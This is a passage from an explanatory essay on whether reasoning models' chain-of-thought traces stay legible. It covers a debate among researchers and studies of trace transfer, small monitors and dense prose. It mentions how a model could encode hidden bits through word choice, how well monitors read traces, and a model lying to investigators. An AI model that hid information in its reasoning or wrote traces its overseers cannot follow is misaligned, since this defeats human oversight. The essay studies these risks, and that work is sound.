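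1a3orn agrees and emphasizes mid-training, where a style can pass from one model to the next. For the same reason, 1a3orn counts o3 and the GPT-5 models as one piece of evidence. If GPT-5 learned "marinade" from o3, its traces aren't independent evidence that training produces such words.

1a3orn also doubts that a model has much to gain from a private code. One commenter had pointed out that a model choosing among eight similar phrases, such as "firm plan", "robust plan" and "sound plan", could encode three bits of hidden information in its choice (2³ = 8). 1a3orn replied that these adjectives already differ slightly in meaning, so a model can record a shade of meaning by using the word that has it. On this view, "watchers" for a grader is jargon that children could easily outdo.

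The most serious objection is that the claim of default drift is hard to test. Its proponents can count an illegible model as evidence for it and attribute a legible one to hidden pressure, which outsiders usually can't check. If both results are compatible with the claim, nostalgebraist asked, what is the point of examining models at all? Schoen had already interpreted R1 both ways, first citing its supposedly illegible traces as evidence of drift, then attributing its legible ones to the training DeepSeek added after R1-Zero.

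Schoen answered that these statements are compatible, because DeepSeek's extra training could have removed most of the problem but not all of it. Schoen also made a similar complaint about the other side, that anyone can blame an illegible trace on a faulty host or a poor training setup after seeing it, but this approach would not have predicted the foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Both complaints are fair. People can explain away any readable model by citing hidden pressure, and any unreadable one by citing a bad setup, so neither explanation should count for much until someone documents the pressure or the fault. The R1 rerun documented a fault in one case. Jose accepted the result, but wrote in a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that Schoen's claims "still hold up pretty well" without the original R1 evidence.

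### What R1-Zero and the readable models can settle

R1-Zero is the closest public example of a large model trained on outcomes with no pressure on its wording, and DeepSeek had a strong incentive to configure it properly. Its poor readability is good evidence that outcome-based training can make reasoning less legible in models from developers other than OpenAI. But DeepSeek didn't report English words changing meaning, the form of drift that matters most to Schoen's argument.

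Legibility scores add little to the comparison. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the average illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. The real gap was probably larger, because the R1 figure comes from the faulty host, so these scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek's efforts to clean up R1 made almost no difference.

The readable models are harder to dismiss than Schoen's argument suggests, but they don't settle the dispute. If each of the nine developers independently had an 80% chance of having applied effective pressure, the chance that all nine did would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%. At 95% each, it would be 63%. Schoen's position therefore requires nearly every developer to have shaped its traces. That is plausible, because DeepSeek published the remedy it used for R1 and others could copy it.

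The nine may not be independent, however, because developers can train on one another's outputs, and a readable style could spread from one model to several. 1a3orn's warning against counting o3 and GPT-5 as two separate cases applies equally to readable models with a common ancestor.

People disagree about which models have readable traces. In the discussion of 1a3orn's list, Jose named R1, Grok 4 and, to a lesser extent, QwQ as models with weird traces, but nostalgebraist includes all three families among the readable ones. Each was relying on the traces they had seen, and no one had scored all three families on a common scale using a verified host.

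Part of the dispute is over what "default" means. When a developer trains a model on readable traces before reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist calls it a good starting point, while Schoen would count it as training on the trace. They can agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it is legible by default. The factual question is whether a model that starts out readable stays readable through long training on outcomes alone.

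### What would count against each side

Schoen's claim would be in doubt if a developer documented a long training run with no pressure on the reasoning trace in which words kept their meanings from checkpoint to checkpoint. One such run could be luck, but several from different developers, at the scale of o3's training, would mean that drift depends on the training setup. Finished models with readable traces but undisclosed training histories are weak evidence against the claim, however many there are.

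If several unrelated models started from clear traces, received no pressure on their wording, and still came to use ordinary words with new meanings, that would be evidence against nostalgebraist and 1a3orn. 1a3orn has asked for independent cases of this kind. If a company stopped all training on traces and legibility then fell over successive models, that would also be hard to reconcile with the idea that starting from clear traces is enough.

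nostalgebraist did make one prediction that outsiders could check. In early 2026, after GPT-5.3-Codex, nostalgebraist wrote that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3, or if the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI ever closed. A few months later, Mythos 5 produced the card-puzzle trace. That is some evidence against the prediction, but such text was rare. The result also fits Schoen's view imperfectly, since the model's odd symbols mostly kept a recognisable function.

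The long loops that followed o3's safety training complicate both positions. According to nostalgebraist, pressure on a trace doesn't reliably make it clearer, so nobody should be confident that Anthropic's accidental supervision made Claude's traces more readable. Schoen replied that these were different kinds of training, and that while imitating examples may have worsened o3's loops, a reward for sounding helpful and polite should push towards clean text.

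### Can weaker models use a stronger model's trace?

Two studies from 2026 compare many models with a common method, though neither measures drift directly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 7,033 problems in mathematics, science and legal-style logic, and collected 84,396 traces.

For problems that all the models had solved, they cut each trace off at many points and gave the beginning to a much smaller model, which had to continue from there and answer. They call the result transfer utility:

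transfer utility = the weak models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points

Transfer utility is meant to capture whether a trace includes the reasoning steps. A trace that states only the final answer would be short and grammatical but would include none of them. If a weak model got 20% right after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it, the score would be the average, 50%.

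More accurate models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Controlling for length barely changed this. There were large exceptions:

| Model | Accuracy on the problems | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

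A strong model can therefore write traces that are useful to weak models. Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 do so, in long traces that often repeat ideas and change approach. GPT-OSS-120B is more concise, and weak models get less from its traces. Those traces don't have o3's degraded vocabulary, so normal-looking words alone don't make reasoning easy to use. As with Astra, the missing steps may matter more than the vocabulary.

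The small models could make good use of traces from R1 and QwQ, which both ranked high, even though Jose's study had named them as models that often write illegible traces. This fits nostalgebraist's experience of the two models, although a trace could contain some gibberish and still help.

Roytburg and colleagues also used small models as monitors to judge whether a trace had reached the right answer. They scored each monitor with F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of wrong traces it caught. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, the monitors scored 0.85 on R1's traces, 0.80 on Kimi K2 Thinking's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On graduate-level science questions, the link between transfer utility and monitoring disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small monitors lacked the knowledge to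 check the facts.

Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models, so their results don't show that o3's or Claude's traces are hard to use. They also didn't test human readers, who might give up on a long, repetitive trace that helps a small model, or easily follow a short one that doesn't. They examined only finished models, so their results can't show whether legibility fell during training.

### Dense grammar in models' answers

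The other comparison is of text that models write for users. Besides their length-penalty experiment, Clark and colleagues collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from a total of 14 models, then looked for features that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. These include strings of nouns ("school bus timetable change"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), objects described as doing things that usually only people or animals do, and word pairs that never occur in a large sample of ordinary text.

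The study compared the model's text with similar human writing, including 2,934 school essays that received high marks, and with a paraphrase made by translating each sentence of the model's text into Japanese and back. The paraphrase keeps roughly the same content, so the model could have avoided any feature that disappears in translation.

All nine of the larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. Most also used longer-range grammatical links, more stacked nouns and more clauses with "that" left out in conversation. The comparison with people is stronger evidence than the comparison with translated copies. Translation software tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing, whoever wrote it, so a distinctive human author would probably also look dense beside a translated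 copy.

The most useful result for explaining traces comes from Olmo 3, an open model available at several stages of training. The gap between its text and the translation was larger for the model trained to follow instructions than for the base model, and larger still for the model trained to reason. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes language denser. But the reasoning model also learned from different example texts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation.

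Clark and colleagues analysed only final replies, and a model's answers may be dense for reasons that don't apply to its traces. The features they counted also differ from the oddities in this history. A missing "that" resembles the clipped grammar of the olympiad proofs, but their method wouldn't detect that "watchers" had come to mean a grader. They also used earlier research on reading to infer how difficult the replies were to read, and didn't measure how well people understood them.

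Newer models don't always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the error ranges didn't overlap. A developer can apparently reverse the trend in answers, though Clark and colleagues couldn't say how Anthropic did it.

### What evaluators say it costs them

People who read traces professionally disagree about whether wording is their biggest problem. Schoen, who reads them at Apollo, maintains that semantic drift already makes it harder for humans to find misalignment. For example, it takes a long time to rule out innocent readings of o3's traces. OpenAI, which relies heavily on automated monitors, considers its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. AISI was more concerned about what Mythos 5 could do without writing any reasoning.

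These reports describe different tasks. An automated monitor that decides when to raise an alarm can often work despite clipped grammar and a few strange words, but an investigator trying to establish why a model lied has to know what "illusions" meant in a particular sentence.

One participant in the 2026 discussions thought the most likely way to lose traces as evidence was for models to write ever denser notes to themselves, without trying to hide anything. Each line might still technically be English but be hard for anyone else to follow. A commenter on the R1 rerun compared monitoring traces to searching a teenager's phone for suspicious messages, arguing that a dangerous model wouldn't announce its plans and that researchers were putting far too much effort into keeping traces readable.

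Developers could try to fix the wording, but a fix might also teach the model to leave things out. Schoen thinks there are probably fixes that would barely affect performance, but doubts that companies would check for this side effect. It might be safer to leave the trace alone and train a separate model to translate it into plain, orderly English, an experiment Schoen would like to see. The translation would be hardest to check for words like "illusions", which Apollo could not define.
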